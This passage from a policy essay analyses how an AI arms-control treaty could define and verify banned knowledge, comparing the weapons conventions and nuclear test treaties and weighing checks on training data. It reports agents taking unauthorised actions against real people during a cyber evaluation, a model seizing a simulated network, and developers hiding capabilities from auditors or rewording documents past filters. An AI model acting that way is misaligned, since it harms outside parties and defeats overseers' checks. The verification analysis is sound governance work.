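Results also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues published theirs six months after the last session. By the time Aguirre and colleagues published their tests of models such as GPT-5 in May 2026, AISI had seen Mythos Preview take over a simulated network on its own. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would grow almost sixfold between annual tests and about 1.6-fold between quarterly ones.

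Nobody could run a large human trial that often for every model. The AI Security Institute studied more than 30 advanced systems in two years, or about 15 a year. If each needed a trial with 860 people, the institute would need about 13,000 participants a year. A more realistic schedule would use automated tests for every new checkpoint and whenever a much better tool appeared. Human trials, perhaps once a year, would check whether the automated tests still predicted what people could do.

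Frequent testing causes more false alarms. If a test wrongly flags a harmless model 5 percent of the time, 20 independent tests have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Gupta and colleagues recommend keeping preliminary screening results separate from confirmed findings. An agreement could do this by treating a failed automated test as a reason to run a larger trial, but not yet as a breach.

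### Tests that create what they look for

To find out whether a model can help someone plan an attack, Gupta and colleagues had participants write attack plans and experts grade them. Anyone who holds the results has a set of attack plans and expert opinions on which are best. Fine-tuning creates a similar problem, since a tester who uses it to bring out a forbidden capability has built a model that has it. Even a list of good test questions shows which knowledge experts consider important.

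Testers can reduce the danger by using harmless substitutes, deleting fine-tuned models and publishing only a summary. But a government accused of a breach would want to check the evidence, which it can't do from a summary.

A test can also do direct harm. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute discovered that agents had gone outside a routine cyber evaluation and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs. If every party to a treaty had to test models for dangerous skills, some would do it with less careful security than the British government's.

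### Deciding with a weak test

Despite these problems, a test can be good enough to act on. Success is much easier to interpret than failure. Mythos Preview took over the simulated network three times, which showed that it could, even though the small number of attempts left its success rate uncertain.

Companies have also acted on modest evidence. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials with novices contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, and that earlier uplift studies often had only 8 to 10 participants. O'Brien and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement at the time that it "could not rule out" that the model gave significant help with weapons. Stricter safeguards are a reasonable response to a risk nobody can rule out, even if later research finds that the risk was small.

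How accurate a test must be depends on the decision it informs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in five new models has a dangerous capability, and that a test flags 80 percent of those models and 10 percent of the others. The chance of having the capability is then about 67 percent for a flagged model and 5 percent for a model that passes.

If the harm from missing a dangerous model would be ten times the burden of the safeguards that prevent it, a government should require safeguards whenever the chance of danger is above 10 percent. The test lets the government exempt models that pass, when it would otherwise have to require safeguards for every model. If the harm would be a hundred times the burden, the threshold falls to 1 percent, and passing this test is no longer enough to exempt a model.

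Accusing another state of breaking a treaty requires stronger evidence than adding safeguards to one's own model. A 67 percent chance that a model has the forbidden capability is more than enough to justify restricting access to its weights until a better test is ready, but an accusation based on the same evidence would have a one in three chance of being false.

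## Naming a purpose or a procedure instead of the knowledge

A trial that could support an accusation under a capability clause might need thousands of participants, and its result could be out of date within months. Drafters could avoid defining either the knowledge or the capability by forbidding training for a particular purpose, just as existing treaties restrict microbes and poisons by purpose. Alternatively, they could require developers to follow a fixed procedure and accept whatever model results.

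### Poisons with lawful uses

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 defines what it bans by purpose and does not list specific microbes. In Article I, reprinted by the National Academies Press, states promise never to make, store or acquire biological agents or toxins of a kind or in an amount that cannot be justified by a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people. A laboratory may therefore keep a small amount of a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine, but not more than vaccine work could need. The treaty has 189 parties, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

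The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 takes the same approach, known as the *general purpose criterion*. Article II, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), defines a toxic chemical as any chemical, whatever its origin, that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Such a chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it is meant for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons.

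Quantities are useful evidence of intentions. Suppose a waterworks needs 10 tonnes of chlorine a year to disinfect drinking water. A store of 12 tonnes fits that purpose, but 400 tonnes would last 40 years, and the owner would have to explain why it had so much.

### A ban and a list that do different jobs

The chemical treaty also has three lists, called *Schedules*, of chemicals that states must declare and open to routine inspection. Schedule 1 contains the most toxic known warfare agents and the ingredients used in the last stage of making them. Chlorine is on none of the lists, but it is a chemical weapon if someone uses it to poison people. Conversely, a state may make small amounts of a Schedule 1 chemical for permitted purposes. People often confuse the lists with the ban. For example, the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* describes Schedule 1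 as a list of chemicals "banned by the treaty".

The difference became important in March 2018, when someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a group of Soviet nerve agents. It was not on any Schedule. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) explains that the OPCW's scientific advisers had considered these agents in 2011 but had found no information they could verify. The Schedules had not changed since the treaty took effect in 1997.

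The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition in October 2018, and the OPCW's Executive Council approved it in January 2019. Any party then had 90 days to object. Russia, which had made its own proposals, objected in April, so the decision went to a conference of all the parties. On 27 November 2019 the conference adopted the joint proposal in the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and most of Russia's proposals in the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019).

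According to Costanzi Research's *CWC Schedule 1 Amendment*, the changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 180 days after the OPCW notified the parties. The changes came 27 months after the attack in Salisbury. Without the objection, the joint proposal could probably have taken effect about eight months earlier.

These decisions placed the new chemicals under the treaty's declaration and inspection rules, which are strictest for Schedule 1. They did not change the ban, because poisoning someone with a Novichok had been a prohibited use of a toxic chemical since 1997.

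The joint proposal defined families of chemicals by a common structure with variable parts. Kelle estimates about 300 billion possible members, not counting some kinds of variation. Critics objected that the families might include substances of fairly low toxicity and that two families might not be enough. Publishing the definition also had a drawback, because the proposal's example structures had not previously appeared in open literature about Novichoks.

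In August 2020, about two months after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another unlisted agent, which combined features of several chemicals the parties had just added to the list. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete. The ban still covered this agent, because the ban does not depend on the list.

### Training for a purpose

An AI agreement could likewise put a broad ban next to short public lists, so that leaving a subject off a list would not make it lawful to build a weapon with it. The ban might read:

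> *Purpose clause:* No Party shall train a general-purpose model, or let anyone in its jurisdiction train one, in order to develop a weapon named in Annex B.

This clause still applies when the knowledge needed for a weapon can be derived from permitted knowledge. A government that trained a model to design a chemical weapon would break the clause whether it used a secret manual or only permitted chemistry. It would probably also break the Chemical Weapons Convention, which already forbids states from developing such weapons, so the clause would add most for weapons that no treaty bans.

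Prohibiting a purpose works poorly for general-purpose models because they nearly always have a lawful one. A company that wants a chatbot to help with homework, tax returns and programming has a good reason to train on almost any document, including a textbook on poisons. If the model learns enough to help a stranger make a weapon, the prohibited purpose is the stranger's, and it arises only after training.

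A test based on design does not help much either. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes a dispute over who decides which equipment that treaty covers. The United States argued that it covers items whose design shows that they could have no use other than the forbidden one, or that they were intended for it. The ICRC notes that few weapons or pieces of equipment would meet those criteria. An AI model that can also write poetry would not meet the first criterion, because it has another use.

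Quantity is much weaker evidence of purpose in AI than in chemistry. Poison gets used up, so a larger attack needs more of it. But a model that has learned a method from one manual can explain it to any number of people, and training it on 400 copies would mostly waste computing time.

The closest counterpart to an excessive quantity is an excessive share of the corpus. Suppose text about enzymes makes up 0.02 percent of the public web and 2 percent of a developer's corpus. The developer would have to explain the hundredfold excess, as the owner of the extra chlorine would. But a company making an assistant for washing-powder chemists would have a good explanation. And even at the ordinary share, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would contain 2 billion tokens about enzymes, which could easily include the one paper that matters.

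Drafters would also need an exception for protective work, such as building filters and testing models. The researchers who steered drug-discovery software towards toxicity did so to warn people about the danger. A purpose clause might well have allowed their experiment, even though it produced thousands of candidate molecules. A government developing weapons could claim the same purpose.

The clause is more useful for fine-tuning than for pre-training. A developer who collects 5,000 documents about making one weapon and fine-tunes a model on nothing else has few innocent explanations. In pre-training, the clause would cover almost none of the knowledge that models learn incidentally.

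### Promising an effort or an outcome

A duty to follow a procedure avoids questions about intentions. Lawyers have long distinguished a promise to take care from a promise to achieve a result. For example, a courier normally promises to deliver a parcel, while a doctor promises careful treatment but not a cure. According to *The Distinction between Obligations de Résultat and Obligations de Moyens*, the French scholar Demogue proposed the distinction for contracts at the start of the twentieth century.

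In international law, an *obligation of result* requires a state to bring about a particular outcome, and an *obligation of conduct* requires it to act in a particular way. The International Court of Justice applied the distinction in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Under an obligation of conduct, a state must act with *due diligence*, using all means at its disposal. The court added that neither kind is automatically more demanding, and that some obligations have features of both.

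Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025) explains that the diligence required of a state depends on scientific knowledge, the risk of harm and the state's capabilities, so the standard can become stricter over time. A state must also regulate private companies with due diligence. If it doesn't, it is responsible for that failure, and nobody has to show that the company acted on the state's behalf.

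A duty to run a stated filter is hard to classify as an obligation of conduct or an obligation of result. In the 1970s Roberto Ago, a rapporteur for the International Law Commission, drafted separate articles on obligations to adopt "a specific course of conduct" and obligations to achieve a result. Running a filter sounds like the first kind. But the ICJ classed the duty to prepare and submit a national climate plan as both "procedural in nature and an obligation of result", and a duty to run a filter is similar, because in both cases the state has either done the required act or not.

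The ICJ also held that submitting a plan is not enough, because its contents matter. By similar reasoning, a court might reject a filtering run as a sham if the developer then put the removed documents back under new names. According to the Commission's later commentary, reproduced by IHRDA, an African human rights institute, the distinction may help determine when a breach has occurred, but it is not the only way to classify obligations. Drafters should therefore define what counts as a breach rather than rely on a label. The table shows how much the choice matters.

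| What the state promises | Developer ran the filter, but the model has the prohibited knowledge | Developer skipped the filter, but the model lacks the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No model will have the knowledge | Breach | No breach |
| Due diligence to keep the knowledge out | Breach if the state could reasonably have done more | Depends on the state's other precautions |
| Every developer will run the stated filter | No breach | Breach |

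Under the last promise, the state would be in breach if one company secretly skipped the filter, even if the state had passed good laws and enforced them carefully. A promise to *require* the filter and take reasonable steps to enforce it would be fairer, but it would bring back arguments about what is reasonable.

### A duty to run a filter

> *Procedure clause:* Each Party shall ensure that anyone in its jurisdiction who trains a general-purpose model first runs the filter in Annex D over every document in the training corpus, including fine-tuning data. The developer shall remove each document that scores 0.5 or more, keep a log of every document's hash and score for five years, and report to the Agency any document it keeps despite such a score and explain why.

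A developer can know before training that it has complied. It keeps a document that scores 0.49 and removes one that scores 0.51, without anyone having to argue over whether either is "about" a weapon. The log can also fit on an ordinary hard disk. For a corpus of 10 trillion tokens in 10 billion documents, 36 bytes per entry comes to 360 gigabytes.

Every developer would remove the same documents from the same data, unless it reported an exception. That would prevent the problem in the Raynaud's example, where two companies deleted different findings and a user could recover them all by questioning both models.

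However, a compliant model may still have the prohibited knowledge. The filter in the earlier example caught 95 percent of the prohibited documents and left 5,000 in the corpus. Even a perfect filter would leave premises from which a model could derive the prohibited knowledge. If a user built a weapon with the model's help, the developer could still produce a complete log, and no state would have broken the agreement.

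A developer could also follow the steps in bad faith, by cutting a forbidden paper into single sentences that each score below 0.5 or by having another model reword the paper until it passes. To prevent this, the drafters could define what counts as a document and forbid anyone to alter one in order to lower its score. The clause would then depend partly on purpose again, but this purpose would be easier to prove, since few developers have an innocent reason to rewrite a paper 50 times and check its score after each attempt.

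A fixed filter goes out of date as well. The drafters could instead require "the best available filter", which would make the duty stricter as filters improved, but developers could no longer be sure they had complied. It seems better to name a filter as the minimum, allow anyone to use a stricter one, and make developers report any serious failure they find. The filter in the annex would then need replacing regularly, preferably at intervals of less than 27 months.

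### A combined clause

Since each kind of clause misses something different, drafters could combine them:

> 1. No Party shall train or use an AI model in order to develop a weapon defined in Annex B, or let anyone in its jurisdiction do so, whatever material the model was trained on.
>
> 2. Each Party shall ensure that developers exclude the kinds of data listed in Annex C from every training corpus.
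>
> 3. Each Party shall ensure that developers run the filter in Annex D over the rest of the corpus, keep the log and report exceptions.
>
> 4. Before releasing a model, a developer shall run the tests in Annex E. If the model reaches a level stated there, the developer shall not release it until the Agency has reviewed it. The Agency has 60 days to complete the review. Reaching the level is not itself a breach.
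>
> 5. The Agency's scientific panel may amend Annexes C, D and E. An amendment applies to training runs that begin more than 30 days after its publication, and lapses after a year unless the Parties approve it.

The clause covers every "AI model" because some of the most relevant biological models are not general-purpose. Paragraph 1 serves the same function as the general purpose criterion. The panel cannot narrow this paragraph, so using a model to develop a weapon remains unlawful even if the other annexes have gaps.

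Under the chemical treaty, one state's objection held up the joint proposal until the next conference. Under this scheme, an amendment takes effect before the parties vote on it, which is much faster but lets a mistaken amendment obstruct research for up to a year. The panel should at least have to evaluate each amendment against published criteria. In the Novichok case, a technical evaluation of this kind found that one group of chemicals in Russia's package did not belong in Schedule 1, and Russia eventually withdrew that group.

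### Bitter food, cold water and washing machines

As a harmless test case from chemistry, suppose Annex B covers any substance so bitter that a trace of it ruins a meal. Drug companies measure bitterness to make medicines easier to swallow, so the panel leaves their measurements out of Annex C. The filter removes papers about the best-known bitter substances. A model trained on the rest could still learn what makes a molecule bitter and propose a bitter molecule that nobody has written about.

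Paragraph 1 would cover anyone who used the model to ruin food with the new substance, much as the chemical treaty covered the unlisted agent used on Navalny. This works only because Annex B defines the substances by their effect, since a list of names would not include the new one.

The review in paragraph 4 could fail if the panel chose the wrong test. A model that has never read about the known substances might do badly on questions about them but still be good at designing new ones. The filter would then have lowered the test score without reducing the danger, so Annex E should test design as well as recall.

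In the biological case, the enzyme for washing powder, Annex C lists any set of more than 1,000 measurements of the enzyme's performance in cold water, and the filter removes most articles that state the best results. Suppose a model trained on everything scores 0.6 at ranking altered enzymes, where 1 means perfect agreement with laboratory results, and a model trained without the listed data scores 0.2. Permitted measurements of other enzymes might close half of that gap, roughly as Maiwald and colleagues found for viral proteins, and raise the second model's score to 0.4.

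If Annex E set the level at 0.35, this model would go to review even though its developer had followed every rule. The Agency could find out which permitted measurements had helped, and the panel could add them to Annex C before the next training run. The combination works fairly well here because the missing knowledge comes from a limited number of laboratories, and each review can improve the list. It would work less well if the panel kept adding related enzymes until researchers had little data left to train on.

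For code, suppose Annex B covers programs that shut down other people's washing machines. A company leaves out records of past attacks, runs the filter, and trains a model to write and test ordinary software. The model becomes so good at programming that it can find flaws in washing machines' software. The company has a lawful purpose, and nothing in the data annex or the filter would have prevented this.

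Only the review applies. It could still be valuable, because 60 days might be enough for the manufacturers to find and repair the flaws with the model's help. But many more models would soon need a review. At the rate of progress the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, models that can now complete cyber tasks only a sixth as long as those at the trigger level would reach that level in about a year. If 60 models a year reached it and the Agency could review 15, the Agency would have to raise the level, let most models through without a proper review, or make every developer of a good programming model wait.

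Governments would also find it harder to agree on paragraph 1 for code. They could ban chemical weapons by purpose because they were willing to give them up, whereas many governments have units that carry out cyberattacks. They might accept a ban on attacking washing machines, but would probably insist on an exception for their intelligence agencies, which could then lawfully train the most capable attack models.

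## What an inspector could check under each definition

Arms-control negotiators have often had to limit things that inspectors could not see. One solution was to define the limited thing by a feature visible from outside. For example, SALT II (the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*), signed in 1979 but never brought into force, limited each side to 820 launchers for land-based missiles with multiple warheads that could hit separate targets. Each side was to check the other's compliance by "national technical means", in practice satellites, radar and listening posts.

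A satellite can photograph a silo but can't count the warheads inside a missile. The treaty's counting rule suited that limitation. Once a country had tested a type of launcher with a multiple-warhead missile, every launcher of that type counted as a multiple-warhead launcher, except those used for testing and training. The Soviet RS-18 missile had flown with one warhead as well as with several, but all its launchers counted. So did every intercontinental missile launcher in the Soviet areas of Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, whatever missile it held. A country that wanted new launchers left out of the count had to make them look different from the outside.

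The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, President Nixon proposed 100, and the Secretary of Defense then insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored all three limits, so ease of monitoring doesn't explain the choice. The Americans most likely settled on 150 because it interfered least with their weapons programme and removed a possible Soviet advantage in large tests.

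Even this measurable limit caused years of argument. The rock under the Nevada test site absorbs more of an explosion's energy than the rock under most other sites, so when seismologists applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska, they got 300 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for the US Congress, notes that officials often put the uncertainty at a factor of two. A test measured at 150 kilotons could have been from 75 to 300. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests measured above the limit, as did about as many American ones. The Reagan administration called a number of the Soviet tests a likely violation, but the report found the measurements consistent with compliance.

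The treaty allowed for one or two slight, accidental breaches a year. A clause on training content needs a similar allowance, because even an honest developer's filter lets some prohibited documents through.

### One document in ten million

Suppose a developer hands over a corpus of 10 billion documents, of which 1,000, or one in ten million, are prohibited. If an inspector reads n documents at random, the chance of missing all the prohibited ones is (1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives

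n = ln 20 / 10⁻⁷ ≈ 30 million.

Reading 30 million documents at one minute each would take 500,000 hours, or a year's work for about 250 people. The readers would also have to recognise every prohibited document they saw.

The inspector could instead run the agreed filter over the whole corpus. A classifier with 100 million weights needs about two operations per weight per token, so filtering 10 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10²¹ operations. 100 H100 chips running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed would finish in about 14 hours.

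Under a topic clause, a document flagged by the filter may still be permitted, so someone would have to judge whether each one is really about a weapon. With a false positive rate of 2 percent, the filter would flag 200 million permitted documents. The procedure clause doesn't require that judgment. The developer had to remove or report every document that scored 0.5 or more, so an unreported one in the training corpus is a breach regardless of its content.

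A small sample is enough to catch a developer who never ran the filter. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, filtering with a classifier at a threshold of 0.5 removed about 1 percent of the main corpus. If 1 percent of an unfiltered corpus scores 0.5 or more, a sample of about 300 documents has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those documents. But a developer who ran the filter and then put 1,000 documents back would still be hard to catch by sampling, so the inspector would have to run the filter over the whole corpus.

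Sampling can also expose breaches by honest developers. The filter in the earlier example left 5,000 prohibited documents in a corpus of about 100 million. An inspector who read 60,000 documents chosen at random from that corpus would have a 95 percent chance of finding a prohibited one. That would be a breach of the specimen topic clause, which forbids any training on the subject, even though the developer had used a good filter in good faith.

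A better test would calibrate the filter against a known quantity, as the seismologists wanted to do with explosions of known size at the Soviet site. The inspector could plant 1,000 harmless documents on a substitute topic before filtering and count how many the filter removed. If it removed 950, its recall on such documents would be 95 percent, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. The result would apply to real prohibited documents only to the extent that the substitutes resembled them, and a developer who recognised the planted documents could remove them by hand.

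Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering*, found no standardised way to check whether developers had applied their copyright filters correctly. They write that compliance with the copyright part of the EU's code of practice rests largely on the developers' own documentation.

Under a data-type clause, the inspector can also compare the corpus with access logs if the suppliers of restricted data keep them, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose. These logs are useful because the data is easy to hide. At 20 tokens a row, all 1,900 measurements of the washing-powder enzyme come to 38,000 tokens, less than half the length of the 200-page manual. The logs would reveal a suspicious download, but not measurements the developer made in its own laboratory.

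### Whether it is the right corpus

All these checks apply to the corpus the developer hands over, which may not be the one it used for training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes ways to catch a false declaration. It builds on Shavit's 2023 framework for checking rules on large training runs, which defined a similar problem but did not solve it.

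In their scheme, the developer gives the inspector a *training transcript*, which consists of the data, the training code and the checkpoints saved during training. The inspector can retrain the model from one checkpoint and see whether the result is close to the developer's next checkpoint. Retraining everything would take as much compute as the original run, so the inspector does this for only a few of the segments between checkpoints.

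An inspector can test the rest with less computation. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and this advantage then fades. If the developer claims to have trained the model on a document between the fifth and sixth checkpoints, the sixth should predict that document noticeably better than the fifth. Checking 1 percent of the data this way takes about 1.3 percent of the computation used for training.

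A dishonest developer might invent a false training history that ends in the real model, for instance by choosing starting weights close to the finished ones. Choi and colleagues therefore require the developer to calculate the random starting weights and the data order from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single character in one document changes both, so the developer can't easily work backwards to a false history.

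The scheme caught several kinds of forgery in experiments, mostly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. It could detect 5 percent extra text in a single segment, or about 25 million tokens by Choi and colleagues' figures. But they concede that it would miss a modest amount of data added in a few places. The manual has only 100,000 tokens, about 1/250 of the addition they detected. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models, because nobody knows the training data in advance.

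Newer proposals rely more on cryptography. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the developer commits to a set of admissible examples and then proves that every update used only those. This covers fine-tuning of a limited set of weights, not pre-training. *ZKPROV* (2025) uses *zero-knowledge proofs* to prove claims about the origin of a language model's training data. These proofs show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a record of the training run that the developer can add to but not alter, so that others can check whether a particular sample was included or left out. This would suit a document clause well, since an inspector could check the papers in the annex one at a time.

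Proving a complete large training run is still far too slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an old image-recognition network. At that speed, proving all 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take more than six months.

Proofs also don't cover runs that the developer never declares. Special hardware could support claims about a data centre that has it, but *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that a state might train powerful models in ordinary data centres or secret facilities. Baker and colleagues suggest combining security features in chips, devices attached to chips, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work. They expect that people could get around the technical measures until research makes substantial progress.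 Even then, their methods are for runs on thousands of chips and could miss fine-tuning on the manual.

### A perfect proof in 1985

Suppose all these problems were solved, and an inspector in 1985 had perfect proof that a model had learned only from a certain set of medical articles. The articles are all permitted, and they include the four findings about fish oil and Raynaud's disease. The proof would establish which facts the model was trained on, but the inspector would still have to make Swanson's discovery to know that those facts suggest fish oil might help Raynaud's patients.

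The proof becomes more useful once somebody suspects a particular conclusion, because the inspector can then search the corpus for the premises known to lead to it. The corpus may still support that conclusion through another argument that nobody has thought of.

### Why the finished model cannot settle it

The inspector could examine the model instead of the corpus. If the model outputs a forbidden conclusion or completes a forbidden task, that is strong evidence that it has the knowledge. But no practical examination can show that derivable knowledge is absent.

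A prohibited conclusion need not be in a model's weights, because a user may supply the missing premises in a prompt. An inspector cannot try every combination of published findings a user might supply, and if one prompt fails to produce the conclusion, another might still succeed.

The inspector also has to recognise the answer. If an inspector in 1985 had asked a model what might help people with Raynaud's disease, the model might have listed fish oil among 20 suggestions. No trial had yet tested the idea, so the inspector would have had no reason to pick it out. Testing for known weapons is easier than testing for unknown ones because experts already have correct answers to mark against.

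Access to the weights is of limited help to an inspector, because searches like Wang, Niu and colleagues' miss many of the facts that support a conclusion. Methods that infer the training data from a finished model can also be inconclusive. *idSCD* (2026), which looks for traces of whole datasets in a model's internals, presents its results as statistical evidence, not definitive proof. Choi and colleagues say that developers can also deliberately hide capabilities from auditors.

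An inspector can sometimes be fairly confident that a model is too weak to be dangerous. A model that can't balance a simple chemical equation, even after fine-tuning and with good tools, is very unlikely to design a new molecule. This confidence is based on the model's general weakness at chemistry, so it doesn't extend to a model that is excellent at chemistry but supposedly lacks one conclusion, the kind of model developers want to sell.

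### Inspecting a purpose

The two nuclear powers also had trouble verifying purpose. An explosion to dig a canal looks the same on a seismograph as a weapons test, so a state could have tested large weapons by calling them engineering. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 closed this gap by applying the 150-kiloton limit on weapons tests to each peaceful explosion as well, so nobody had to decide what an explosion was for.

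An AI agreement that kept a purpose clause would have to rely on evidence about people, such as budgets, contracts, orders and staff testimony. Baker and colleagues point out that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty. If each person who knows about a project has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure is 99 percent for a project with 100 such people and 14 percent for a project with three. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to expose the pre-training of a frontier model, which takes a large staff, than the fine-tuning of one for a weapon, which three people could do.

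The table compares the six clauses. "Declared corpus" means the data that the developer says it used.

| Clause | What the inspector examines | Access needed | What a clean result proves | How cheating would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Declared corpus and the annex | Hashes for exact copies, full text for near-copies | The declared corpus has no recognisable copy of a listed text | A match; rewordings and small secret additions don't show |
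| Topic | Whether declared documents are "about" the subject | Full text, with people or a classifier to judge it | The inspector found no more than an honest filter might miss | Far too much prohibited material; a deliberately weak filter looks like an honest mistake |
| Data-type | Tables of measurements and suppliers' records | Databases, corpus and access logs | The declared corpus is within the limit | A download missing from the declaration; the developer's own measurements don't show |
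| Capability | The finished model | The model without refusals, preferably with its weights | Testers could not bring out the capability with the effort they made | Success on the test; a hidden capability looks like an absent one |
| Purpose | Plans, budgets, staff and fine-tuning data | Offices, records and witnesses | Nobody found evidence of a weapons project | An order, a witness or a dataset with no lawful use; a small secret team may leave none of these |
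| Procedure | Corpus and filter log | Corpus, log and filter | The declared corpus meets the filter's threshold | A wrong score or an unreported document over the threshold |

### Secrets on both sides

Developers have good reasons to keep a corpus private, since it may contain trade secrets and personal data. The definition partly determines how much they have to show an inspector.

An inspector could check a thousand papers against a strict document clause without reading any of the corpus. Before training, the developer hashes every document, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, which it publishes. This structure is called a *Merkle tree*. For 10 billion documents it has 34 levels, so the developer can prove that a document is in the tree by revealing about 34 hashes, or roughly one kilobyte. If the developer sorted the document hashes first, it can also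 prove that a listed paper is absent by showing the two adjacent hashes between which the paper's hash would fall.

Hashes miss edited copies, though. To catch those, the inspector needs the text or something computed from it. To judge whether a document is about a weapon, somebody has to read it or trust a program that does. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds a similar problem with personal data, where people can test whether a model reveals information about them but can't verify that the developer never used it, and regulators may need the dataset itself. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on computers trusted by both sides, with no outside connection. Under a treaty, rival governments would have to agree on who builds those computers.

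Under a capability clause, the inspector needs secrecy too, because a developer who knows the test questions can train the model to pass, and questions about weapons may be dangerous to share. A protocol by Liang and colleagues solves part of this problem. The developer commits to the weights cryptographically before the auditor chooses the test texts, then proves the model's score on those texts without revealing the weights. For the operations the prototype covers, the proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights.

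The developer still sees the questions, so the auditor can't safely reuse them for the next model. The proof also covers only a score on fixed texts. For trials with people or tests that involve fine-tuning, either the developer has to give the inspector a working model, or the inspector has to bring the test to the developer. Either way, the inspector must know that the tested model is the one in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests comparing hashes of the weights, and estimates that a secure way to do this is one to four years away.

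### Counting too much

The easiest clauses to check refer to things that already exist when the inspector arrives, such as a file, a score or a log. A conclusion that a model could derive, or help that it could give to a stranger, is only a possibility until someone gets the model to produce it. The procedure and document clauses are therefore easy to check but miss derived knowledge. The capability and purpose clauses cover it, but an inspector can find only weak evidence that a model complies with them.

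SALT II dealt with a similar difficulty by overcounting. An AI agreement could do the same by counting models by type. If one model reached the forbidden level in a test, every model trained on a similar corpus with at least as much computing would count as having reached it. An inspector would need to check only the corpus and the amount of computing, and a developer would gain nothing by hiding a capability that a similar model had already shown. To get an exemption, a developer would have to show a relevant difference, such as a whole kind of data missing from the model's corpus.

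The rule would also cover harmless models, with more serious consequences than in SALT II. That treaty let each side keep 820 multiple-warhead launchers, so a single-warhead missile counted by mistake used up one of the 820. A complete ban permits none, so a harmless model counted by mistake would be unlawful. Counting by type therefore fits better with the review in the combined clause, where the same mistake would delay a release by up to 60 days.
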